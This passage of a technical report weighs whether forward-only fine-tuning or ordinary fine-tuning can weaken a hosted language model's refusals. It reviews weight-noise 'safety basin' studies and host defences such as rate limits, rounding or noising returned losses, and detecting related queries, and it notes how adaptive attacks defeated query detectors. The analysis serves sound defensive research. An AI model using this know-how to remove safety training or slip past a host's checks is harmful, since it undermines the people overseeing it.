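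In the two-weight example, the task gradient g is (2, 6). If the refusal-loss gradient h is (1, −1) and the learning rate is 0.01, a step along (1, 1) leaves the refusal loss unchanged, and a step along (1, −1) raises it by 0.08. The average rise is 0.04, the same as for a first-order step. Training on examples of refusals would instead lower the refusal loss, because g would point roughly the same way as h.

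So the training data determines whether refusals get stronger or weaker on average, and leaving out backpropagation doesn't change that. Noise has a separate effect. If h is (3, −1), then g · h is zero and the task has no average effect on refusals, but each step still raises or lowers the refusal loss by 0.16. Over many steps these changes tend to cancel, while the weights keep drifting in random directions. Whether the drift does harm depends on how much the weights can randomly change before refusals weaken.

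### Random changes to the weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four safety-trained models along random directions and tested the shifted models on 80 harmful requests. The attack success rate stayed close to its original level for small shifts, then rose almost like a step function beyond a certain distance. The paper calls the region before this rise a "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start.

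An ordinary safety test is a poor measure of this basin's size. On a longer list of 520 harmful requests, all four unmodified models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less, but under random shifts, refusals held up best in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and worst in Vicuna-7B.

Moving a model's weights in a harmful direction is far more dangerous than moving them in a random one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated with 99% confidence that, at one level of noise, over 90% of random directions left the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. A short movement in the most damaging direction they found broke the model. First-order training on harmful data also moved the weights in a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, maths and coding survived. *AsFT* (2025) likewise finds that a model stays safe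 over a much shorter distance in harmful directions than along the line between its versions with and without safety training.

According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), one large update can move a model out of the basin, while many small ones might leave it inside. Forward-only training takes many small steps, but they can add up, so the model's safety depends on whether its final weights are still in the basin.

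A more recent experiment found that safety declined gradually rather than suddenly. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added three levels of random noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured attack success with three judges: a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a check for refusal phrases. The table gives these rates in percent, average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks, and perplexity on general text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

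| Weight noise | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Low | 10.4 | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 13.9 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| High | 20.8 | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |

Noise weakened the refusals according to all three judges, but the high setting raised the attack success rate by six points under the HarmBench classifier and by 15 under the phrase check. Some of the extra "successes" may be muddled answers that neither refuse nor help. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues rounded the weights and internal values of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to four bits. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so it could no longer produce sensible text. Its attack success rate was then 100% under the phrase check, 72% under Llama Guard and 0% under the HarmBench classifier.

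With high weight noise, Qwen2's score rose from 33.3% to 39.9% by the phrase check but fell from 29.7% to 24.9% by the HarmBench classifier.

It isn't clear why Liu and colleagues saw a gradual decline while Peng and colleagues saw a sudden drop. Only Peng and colleagues scaled their noise to the size of each layer. In the newer experiment, noise that raised the HarmBench rate by six points also lowered task accuracy by eight points. Ordinary tests would probably reveal this much random damage from a forward-only run, if they covered more than the training task.

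Random weight changes can also make a model look safer. Peng and colleagues found that slightly shifting a model's weights made prompts designed to get past particular models' refusals much less effective. A before-and-after test that relied on such prompts could therefore show improved safety after almost any training. Testing with plain harmful requests avoids this problem.

### Forward-only training on safety data

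Liu and colleagues also used forward-only training to strengthen refusals. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of first-order training on safety examples, which lowered its HarmBench attack success rate from 10.7% to 6.7%. They then added ten forward-only steps on data from the same safety dataset. One version changed all the layers, and another changed only the four layers that harmed safety most when disturbed.

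The table shows how well the refusals then survived various disturbances. Each cell gives two attack success rates in percent, the first from the HarmBench classifier and the second from the phrase check.

| Disturbance after training | First-order only | Plus ten forward-only steps, all layers | Plus ten forward-only steps, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.7 |
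| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 / 13.7 | 6.7 / 8.3 | 9.0 / 10.0 |
| Weights and internal values rounded to 4 bits | 14.7 / 31.7 | 14.0 / 33.3 | 12.3 / 27.3 |
| High weight noise | 12.0 / 14.7 | 12.0 / 14.7 | 10.7 / 15.6 |
| Noise in internal values | 21.1 / 26.4 | 19.7 / 24.9 | 19.9 / 23.3 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but they are small and uneven. The clearest gain came from the all-layer version after rounding the weights, where the HarmBench rate fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. If the test used 300 requests, which would fit the reported rates, this is a difference of seven responses. Under high weight noise, the all-layer version made no difference, and it had hardly changed the model, with perplexity going from 9.4069 to 9.4067. The four-layer version did better on the HarmBench classifier under that noise but slightly worse on the phrase check.

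Results for Qwen2 were also mixed. With the strongest noise in the model's internal values, the all-layer version lowered the HarmBench rate from 13.9% to 11.7%. With medium noise in the weights, the rate rose from 13.3% to 13.9%.

One comparison suggests that the forward-only steps themselves helped. Ten more steps of first-order training gave a higher average attack success rate than ten forward-only steps under every disturbance that Liu and colleagues compared. They still don't recommend forward-only training for all of safety training, because they predict from their analysis that it would need smaller steps and more of them. They use it only as a final stage, after first-order training has already made the model safe.

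These ten steps didn't weaken refusals, which is unsurprising because they lowered the loss on safety examples. With other examples, the same update formula would change the model differently. The experiment tested rounding and noise but not further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the refusals would persist after a user fine-tunes the model.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It typically combines two losses, one that pushes the model away from the material to forget and one that preserves its performance on other material. The removal is often fragile, and a little training on the forgotten material can restore the knowledge.

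*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of training method affects this fragility. It compared first-order methods such as Adam with a forward-only method, using the same unlearning losses. In the main tests, the researchers tried to make models forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. They also tested removing hazardous biology knowledge and facts about invented authors.

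On the Harry Potter test, the forward-only models at first recalled more of the books than models trained with the other methods, and they also lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. But after Lang and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits, the forward-only models recalled much less of the forgotten text than the others. They also recalled the least after 100 steps of retraining on some of the forgotten material. On the biology test, the forward-only models also unlearned less at first but were more resistant to retraining.

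The weaker general performance complicates the comparison, because a damaged model would recall less of everything. Results from a combined method suggest that damage is not the whole explanation. The method alternates between blocks of Adam steps and blocks of forward-only steps, ending with a forward-only block. On the Harry Potter test, it preserved the model's other knowledge, removed more knowledge of the books than the alternatives did, and still resisted both rounding and retraining better than Adam alone.

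Some of the benefit appeared without forward-only training. A version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each entry in its update held up better under rounding than ordinary Adam, and so did a first-order method that adds random noise to the weights during training. However, the forward-only method held up best of these under retraining.

Lang and colleagues suggest that forward-only training reaches a different region of the loss landscape. To check, they averaged the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and tested the resulting models. Unlearning scores stayed steady when they mixed models trained with Adam and its sign-only version, but not when they mixed models trained with Adam and the forward-only method. This suggests that the Adam and forward-only solutions lie in separate basins.

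Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, whereas a model trained to refuse may still know what it refuses to explain. Lang and colleagues did not measure refusals. Their results show that a behaviour taught partly by forward-only steps can be harder to undo, but not whether forward-only training weakens refusals that a model already has.

### Whether smoothing protects refusals

Both groups explain their results by smoothing. Paired loss evaluations measure the loss at shifted weights, so on average they give the exact gradient of a smoothed loss,

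L_ε(θ) = E[L(θ + εz)],

which is the average loss over random shifts around θ. For a small ε, this is approximately

L(θ) + ½ε² × (sum of the curvatures at θ).

The second term penalises curvature. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a loss of zero, but the curvatures add up to 2 at one and 20 at the other. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed losses are 0.01 and 0.10. Forward-only training would therefore favour the flatter setting, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In the earlier example, a² + 3b², the curvature is the same everywhere, so the penalty is always 0.04 and has no effect on training.

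*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) shows this preference on an artificial loss function with a shift of 0.1. Forward-only training lowered the sum of the curvatures over 100,000 steps. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for safety training. They define a model's robustness gap as L_ρ(θ) − L(θ), the average rise in loss under random noise of size ρ. If first-order training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, one sufficiently small forward-only step on the smoothed loss reduces this gap on average.

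This is limited evidence about refusals. The penalty is proportional to ε², and Liu and colleagues used shifts more than 30 times smaller than those in the artificial test, which makes ε² over 1,000 times smaller. The penalty could still matter in a large model, where it sums over many more curvatures, but ten steps leave little time for it to have an effect. Real training also rarely stops at a gradient of exactly zero.

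The penalty applies only to the training loss. If that loss measures safety, flattening it could make refusals more robust. Forward-only training on film reviews would favour a flat loss on film reviews, which wouldn't necessarily affect refusals.

Flatness also describes the average direction, and harmful fine-tuning doesn't follow an average direction. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a model scores p on a safety test, on average, after random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the noisy version of the fine-tuned model will score at least

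Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found that p was at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The guarantee therefore drops to 50% once fine-tuning has moved the weights by about 0.004. The random noise itself moves seven billion weights by a total distance of about 250, some 65,000 times as far. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee loose, and real models may do much better. Lang and colleagues' retraining tests do suggest some practical protection against directed changes, but only for unlearning.

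### Evolution strategies and forgetting

Evidence for the opposite concern comes from evolution strategies, a related family of forward-only methods. At each step, the program creates N randomly shifted versions of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the versions that did better:

θ ← θ + α × (s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + s_N z_N) / N,

where α sets the step size and each s is a version's score, rescaled so that the N scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The usual comparison is GRPO, a first-order reinforcement-learning method. It samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

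In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. With evolution strategies, the model made almost all its progress on the puzzle in about 200 steps, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling as training continued, eventually to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, that score stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues concluded that this drift caused the forgetting.

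Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain most of the drift as a random walk. Because the scores always have a variance of 1, each step is about α√(d/N) long, even when the differences between scores are pure noise. After T steps in unrelated directions, the total distance is about α√(dT/N). They trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each, with N = 30 and α = 0.00075. The table compares the predicted and measured distances. It also shows the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which it scored 77.5% before training.

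| After task | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO distance | MMLU, evolution strategies | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8 | 78.3 |

Almost all of the distance comes from the random walk, so the part of the movement that taught the model its tasks must be comparatively short. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the accumulated drift makes training unstable.

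The forgetting was less consistent than the drift. Under evolution strategies, the MMLU score fell by 3.7 points, but the instruction-following score rose by 2.2. Under GRPO, the instruction-following score fell by 1.3 points. Hoy and colleagues also moved the finished models further in the direction each method had changed them. Over the same distance, moving in GRPO's direction damaged general ability more than moving in the evolution strategies direction, which had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. A large change can therefore do less harm than its size suggests if it is mostly in irrelevant directions.

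In an August 2026 reply, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues challenged the claim that drift causes forgetting, calling the link "unverified". They trained four models and again found much more drift than under GRPO, by a factor of 41 to 44, but the models largely kept their other abilities. For one model trained on difficult maths problems, average accuracy on four unrelated tests rose from 42.9% to 44.0%, compared with 45.6% under GRPO. They could also undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, before performance on the trained task fell noticeably, so much of the drift seems to have had little effect on what the model could do.

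Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different training tasks and tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. The newer models didn't keep every ability either. The largest, which has seven billion weights, fell from 53.8% to 53.3% in average single-answer accuracy on the five tests outside its training task.

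These drift figures may not apply to MeZO, because none of these studies measured how far it drifts. Ba and colleagues point out that evolution strategies are mathematically identical to MeZO if they use paired measurements and the same objective and shifts. But the versions in these experiments took one measurement per direction and rescaled the scores, which keeps every step long. MeZO multiplies its direction by the projected gradient, so it moves little when the loss is nearly flat along that direction.

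Hoy and colleagues didn't measure refusals either, but the distance their model's weights moved can be roughly compared with the noise tests. After four tasks, the weights had moved by 173 in total, or about 0.0027 per weight. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 90% under random noise of 0.003 per weight. If the two models tolerate noise equally well, random drift of this size would leave most refusals in place. However, Hoy and colleagues' model is smaller, and smaller models tend to have narrower basins. The comparison also leaves out the part of the update that the training data determines, which could weaken refusals over a much shorter distance.

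## Limiting the number of queries and the precision of returned losses

Forward-only training needs thousands of loss measurements, which a host can limit, make less precise or monitor. These defenses matter mainly on a server that loads users' adapters, because the other hosted interfaces either prevent paired loss evaluations on the weights or make them pointless.

The table compares six defences. No published study appears to have tested any of them against an outside user who trains a hosted language model this way, so most of the verdicts are inferences from related experiments.

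| Defence | What it blocks | Cost to honest users | Effect of the estimator's noise | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Nothing outright, but a run may take months or years | High if every request counts, lower if only new adapters do | Helps the host | Inferred from measured step counts |
| Withholding losses | Training on the loss, but not on scores of the text | Harder to check confidence or overfitting | No difference | Measured for text scores on ordinary tasks, otherwise inferred |
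| Rounding losses | Small differences within a single pair | Low | No difference to how much training slows | Inferred |
| Adding noise to losses | Nothing outright, but training slows | Low for rough monitoring, higher for close comparisons | No difference to how much training slows | Measured on ordinary tasks, with noise that the trainer added |
| Watching the loss curve | Nothing by itself, but it may reveal a long run | False alarms and delays | Helps the host | Inferred |
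| Detecting related queries | Repeated measurements that the detector recognises | False alarms on similar queries | Helps the host | Measured for image classifiers, inferred for weights |

### Rate limits

MeZO's 20,000-step runs on OPT models needed 40,000 loss measurements, each averaged over a batch of 16 examples. If a host allowed 100 of these batch measurements a day, such a run would take 400 days. If the host counted each example separately toward the limit, the run would take 6,400 days, or more than 17 years.

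Shorter runs can also teach a model a lot, so 400 days is not a minimum. In Malladi and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large reached 89.6% accuracy on SST-2 and 66.7% on TREC after 10,000 forward passes, compared with 90.5% and 76.9% after 200,000 passes with slightly different settings. At 100 passes a day, the short run would take 100 days and the long one 2,000.

Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024) used an even shorter run in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*. They raised OPT-13B's F1 score on SQuAD from 46.2 to 73.5 in 2,000 steps, even though they added noise to the measurements to protect privacy. Under the same limit, 2,000 steps would take 40 days. How many steps it would take to weaken a model's refusals is unknown, so a host can't work out a safe limit from these figures.

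The estimator's noise helps the host because it makes forward-only training take so many steps. If forward-only training needed only the 625 steps that Adam takes, at two calls each, it would finish in less than two weeks under a limit of 100 calls a day.

A limit would burden honest users less if the host counted new adapters instead of requests. A limit of 100 requests a day would make a hosted model useless to most businesses, since an honest customer may load only a few adapters but send thousands of requests to each. Forward-only training needs two new settings of the adapter at every step, so a limit of 100 new adapters a day would still stretch the 20,000-step run to 400 days. Most customers would never notice that limit, but those who compare many versions of an adapter would. A limit on each account also works only if the host can stop one person from opening many accounts.

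### Withholding losses

If a host returns only text, a user who can choose the weights can still train the model by scoring that text. Malladi and colleagues trained OPT-13B to maximise its F1 score on SQuAD, which depends only on the words in the model's answers. The score rose from 46.2 to 78.5, compared with 84.7 after training on the ordinary loss. On TREC, as described earlier, training on accuracy worked much worse than training on the loss. Withholding losses can therefore make training less effective, but how much varies a lot between tasks.

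Noise in the gradient estimate doesn't affect this defence. The defence either removes the loss or leaves the user with a cruder score, and the random direction adds the same kind of error in both cases.

These limits deprive honest users of useful information. Token probabilities help them judge how confident a model is in an answer and compare models on their own text. In a managed fine-tuning job, the loss on examples kept out of training can show that the model has started to memorise its training data.

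Researchers have shown that the losses a commercial fine-tuning service reports can be used to guide optimisation. Hosts therefore have a reason to consider what their fine-tuning jobs report, as well as what their models return. But hiding a managed job's loss from the user doesn't change what the model learns, because the host's training program still has access to it.

### Rounding losses

Rounding lets a host keep reporting losses while hiding small differences between them. MeZO used ε = 0.001 when training all the weights of the OPT models, so each projected gradient was the difference between two losses divided by 0.002. Rounding to two decimals can change each loss by up to 0.005 and the difference by up to 0.01. Dividing by 0.002 gives an error of up to 5 in the projected gradient.

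Suppose the true projected gradient is 2, so the two losses differ by 0.004. If they are 0.456 and 0.452, they round to 0.46 and 0.45, and the user calculates a projected gradient of 5. If they are 0.453 and 0.449, both round to 0.45, and the user gets 0. If the losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding points, the user gets 5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, so the average is still 2.

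Rounding can make a single loss measurement useless without removing the signal from a long run. Each step uses new examples and a new direction, so the rounding errors tend to cancel over many steps, as the estimator's own errors do. Rounding therefore means the run needs more steps, not that it necessarily fails.

The size of the error also depends on ε, which the user sets. Malladi and colleagues used 0.01 for their LoRA adapters on OPT models and 0.1 for their prefixes, so rounding to two decimals causes errors of at most 0.5 and 0.05, respectively. This comparison is rough because the projected gradients may also be smaller for adapters, but it means that no number of decimals is safe for every kind of run.

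When the shifts are very small, rounding hides almost all differences between the two losses in a pair. *Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average difference of 0.000032, against an average loss of 0.45. It lists shifts between one and six millionths. If a host rounded those losses to two decimals, only about three pairs in 1,000 would show a difference, and that difference would be about 300 times the true average.

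Rounding is less effective if the host rounds each token's log-probability instead of the average loss, because the errors partly cancel when the user averages over many tokens. With 100 tokens, the typical error in the average is about ten times smaller than the error in one token.

Experiments on numerical precision offer some indirect evidence. *Robust and Efficient Zeroth-Order LLM Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Bayesian Subspace Optimizer* (Feng and Huang, 2026) reports that existing forward-only methods collapse or get much worse when training uses low-precision numbers, while its own method, which treats every measurement as noisy, stays robust. But low precision also affects the weights and every calculation inside the model, so these results don't show what would happen if a host rounded only the losses it returned.

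Rounding returned losses to two decimals would have little effect on most honest users. They could still see a loss fall from 0.69 to 0.11, but they would not have enough precision to choose between two versions of a model whose losses differ by 0.003.

### Adding noise to losses

A host could also add a random number to each loss before returning it. If that number has a standard deviation of σ, the resulting error in the projected gradient has a standard deviation of σ / (√2 × ε). For σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this is about 7.

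The user then multiplies the error by the random direction z, just like the true projected gradient. If G is the typical size of the true projected gradient, the average squared length of the update grows by a factor of

1 + σ² / (2ε²G²).

The number of steps grows by roughly the same factor, according to the bound on progress per step discussed earlier. If G is 7, the noise in this example roughly doubles the number of steps, so the 400-day run takes about 800 days. If G is 2, the noise multiplies the number of steps by 13.5. Rounding losses to two decimals acts like noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which would roughly double the number of steps when G is 2.

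This factor doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the estimator's noise neither strengthens nor weakens the defence. However, an outside user needs far more extra readings to double a run of 40,000 than to double a short one.

Privacy research provides the closest measurements. A fine-tuned model can reveal which examples it was trained on, and adding noise during training limits this. In forward-only training, the examples influence the model only through the projected gradient, which is a single number at each step, so adding noise to that number is enough.

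In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for OPT-13B on 1,000 SQuAD examples. They capped the size of each example's loss difference at C, summed the differences in the batch and added a random number to the sum. The table shows the results after 75,000 steps of about 16 examples each, with one of the two kinds of noise they tried. The run without noise also had no cap.

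| Average size of the noise | F1 score on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.2 |
| No noise | 86.9 |
| 4.6 × C | 82.9 |
| 16.3 × C | 80.5 |
| 30.8 × C | 77.6 |

The differences in a batch of 16 can total at most 16 × C, so the average noise in the last row was almost twice the largest possible signal. The model still improved by 31 points. The 2,000-step run mentioned above also had heavy noise, averaging 10.5 × C with batches of about 20.

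*DPZero* adds noise to the same quantity, and its experiments on RoBERTa and OPT models also succeeded. Noise on a single number disrupts training much less than noise on every weight. Liu, Lou and colleagues report that their model did not converge at all when they added privacy noise more directly.

A host shouldn't expect noise alone to block forward-only training. Noise may still hinder an outside user more than these experiments suggest, because the researchers controlled the noise and could cap each loss difference before adding it, while an outside user would receive losses that were already noisy. The 75,000-step runs also needed 150,000 loss measurements, which would take 1,500 days at 100 a day, so noise may be most useful together with a rate limit.

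Noise in the returned losses also makes the random part of each update larger, and the tests described earlier showed that large enough random weight changes can weaken refusals. Noisy losses could therefore leave the user with a model that is worse at ordinary tasks but no safer, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### The 2021 defences for image classifiers

In 2021, before MeZO, two groups studied using noise to protect image classifiers from people who estimate gradients from queries. The attacker in their experiments had no access to the classifier's weights and tried to find a slight change to an image that would make the classifier mislabel it. Many such attacks use the same kind of gradient estimate as forward-only training, but shift the image's pixels instead of the model's weights.

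In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added a little random noise to every image before classifying it. They tested six attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and allowed 20,000 queries per image. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average attack success rate |
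|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 87.9% |
| 0.001 | 76.10% | 29.5% |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 10.0% |

This is a large benefit for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the same design and found that the result depends on α, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's shifts. Their upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs is proportional to

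(α + √2/2)².

When the noise and the shifts are equally large, this is about six times its value without noise. But in one test on small images with both set to 0.01, an attack still succeeded almost every time. The attacker can't keep enlarging the shifts, because larger shifts make the estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased one attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

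Both groups also tested attackers who averaged the answers to repeated queries, which helped only partly. In one of Byun and colleagues' tests, averaging raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 46.6% but took 20 times as many queries. A longer attack that used the same number of queries without averaging reached 31.0%. Qin and colleagues found that when the total number of queries was fixed, averaging sometimes made attacks less successful.

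Byun and colleagues give a theoretical reason why averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of noise. If noise is added to the input of a nonlinear model, the average output differs from the output without noise. Their example is a function that sums the squares of its inputs. With 150,528 inputs, as in a typical ImageNet picture, and noise of 0.01, the average output at zero is about 15 instead of 0. This argument is weaker against paired measurements, where the attacker subtracts one measurement from the other. In their example, the noise raises the average by the same amount everywhere, so the subtraction cancels the increase.

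These defences protected classifiers against altered inputs and haven't been tested against altered weights. They may protect weights less well, because an attack on an image fails if it doesn't find a small enough change within its query budget, while a training run can keep making slow progress for as long as the host allows it. The privacy experiments are consistent with this, and are a better guide than the classifier results because they added noise to forward-only fine-tuning itself.

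### Watching the loss curve

A host that runs a fine-tuning job sees the loss at every step. If the host instead runs a server that loads adapters, it could calculate the loss from the token probabilities it returns, but only if it knows which text the user treats as the correct answer. A loss that falls steadily on the same examples, while the adapter keeps changing, suggests that someone is training a model.

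The estimator's noise probably helps the host notice this in time, because it slows the run. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 0.69 to 0.20 during a run and varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a run of 20,000 steps, the average loss over the second 1,000 steps is 0.0245 lower than over the first 1,000. That is more than five times the random error in the comparison, so the trend is clear after a tenth of the run. In a first-order run of 625 steps, an equally clear comparison takes two blocks of 100 steps, or about a third of the run. Real losses don't fall this evenly, but a slower run should generally give the host more warning.

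A host can't tell the purpose of the training from the loss curve. A falling loss means that the model is getting better at predicting the examples, whatever they contain, so training on film reviews and training on harmful answers could produce the same curve. The host would have to look at the examples or test the resulting model to tell them apart.

There seem to be no published measurements of how well loss curves distinguish harmful fine-tuning from honest fine-tuning. A host that stopped jobs with unusual loss curves would also stop some customers who had unusual but harmless data or badly chosen settings. Having staff review the flagged jobs instead would delay honest customers. On a model-training service, a falling loss would be useless as a warning sign because every customer is trying to lower the loss.

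### Detecting related queries

A host might be able to recognise the closely related requests that produce paired loss evaluations. This idea also comes from research on image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed comparing each new query with earlier ones, because an attacker searching for an image the classifier will mislabel sends many nearly identical versions of it.

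Later detectors follow the same plan. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes their usual parts: the classifier, a program that reduces each query to a set of features, a store of past queries and a threshold for how similar two queries may be. *Blacklight* (2020) compares short fingerprints of each image, which is fast, and rejects queries that match earlier ones too closely. It keeps one store for all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker.

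In the first tests, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a wide range of attacks to 0%. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for the store to be emptied each day would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors, including Blacklight, against attacks that adapted to the defence. Adapting raised the best attacks' success rates from close to 0% to almost 100% against all four, on several datasets and with practical numbers of queries. The success rates stayed high when the researchers changed the detectors in several ways. Two of the four tracked each account separately, which Feng and colleagues consider easy to defeat because new accounts are cheap.

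Honest users can trigger these detectors too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that comparing queries one at a time produces false positives, because harmless queries can be very similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, which may show almost the same scene for hours.

To detect forward-only training, a host might only need to look for exact repeats rather than judge similarity, because both measurements in a pair use the same text. In MeZO's OPT runs, each training example appeared in 640 loss measurements on average. The estimator's noise makes training take longer, which leaves more repetitions to find. But repetition alone is weak evidence of training, because an honest customer who tests a model on the same questions every night also repeats each question 365 times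 a year.

The adapters might be more revealing. The weights in each pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of a midpoint, which moves a little from step to step. Successive versions of an honestly trained adapter would rarely form such pairs. A host could look for this pattern by storing or fingerprinting the adapters its users load, but this would take extra storage and mean keeping a record of customers' work. Nobody appears to have built or tested such a detector, and the history of the image detectors is a good reason not to rely on one until people have tried hard to defeat it.

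## Ordinary fine-tuning jobs and the checks on data and finished models

A host that blocked every paired loss evaluation could still weaken its own model's refusals by running an ordinary fine-tuning job. The user of a managed job can't choose the weights but doesn't need to, because the host computes the exact gradient of the loss on the user's examples, updates the weights and serves the result. A managed job takes one upload, while forward-only training by an outside user can take tens of thousands of loss measurements through an interface that few hosts have reason to open.

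### How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples written to undo its safety training. This cost less than $0.20, and the resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. The only training setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old, so these exact results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the paper's test set of 330 harmful instructions, now known as HEx-PHI.

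*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to test two open models after training them on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the rows marked "extra safety training", the models first learned from about 10,000 additional refusal examples.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
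|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety training | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The full-weight results may overstate the risk from a typical managed job. Training on 100 examples also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 68.6 to 55.0, which few customers would accept. But general damage doesn't fully explain the rise in attack success, because Qwen's rate still rose to 63.6% although it lost less than five points on MMLU. The LoRA results are probably closer to what a service like Google's would produce, since it trains an adapter. With LoRA, 100 harmless examples did little, but 5,000 raised Llama's attack success rate to 44.8% while its MMLU score fell by only about three points,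 so a customer who checked only general ability could easily miss the rise in attack success.

Training on school mathematics can have a similar effect. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was between 34% and 39% on three sets of harmful requests. The rate before training, measured in a separate run on the same model, was 7%. Training on medical questions or general instructions gave almost the same results.

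The harmless-data results from 2026 come from models with two to eight billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models are as fragile. Some evidence on larger commercial models comes from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which repeated eight published attacks through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and confirmed that all eight worked. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as open to this kind of training, so some customers can still tune one of the model families tested. None of these studies tested newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google lets customers tune. Newer models could plausibly have the same weakness, but these results can't show how large it is.

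### Screening the uploaded examples

A loss curve doesn't show what the training examples contain, so many hosts check the examples before training. Microsoft's Azure service does this automatically. If its classifiers find harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

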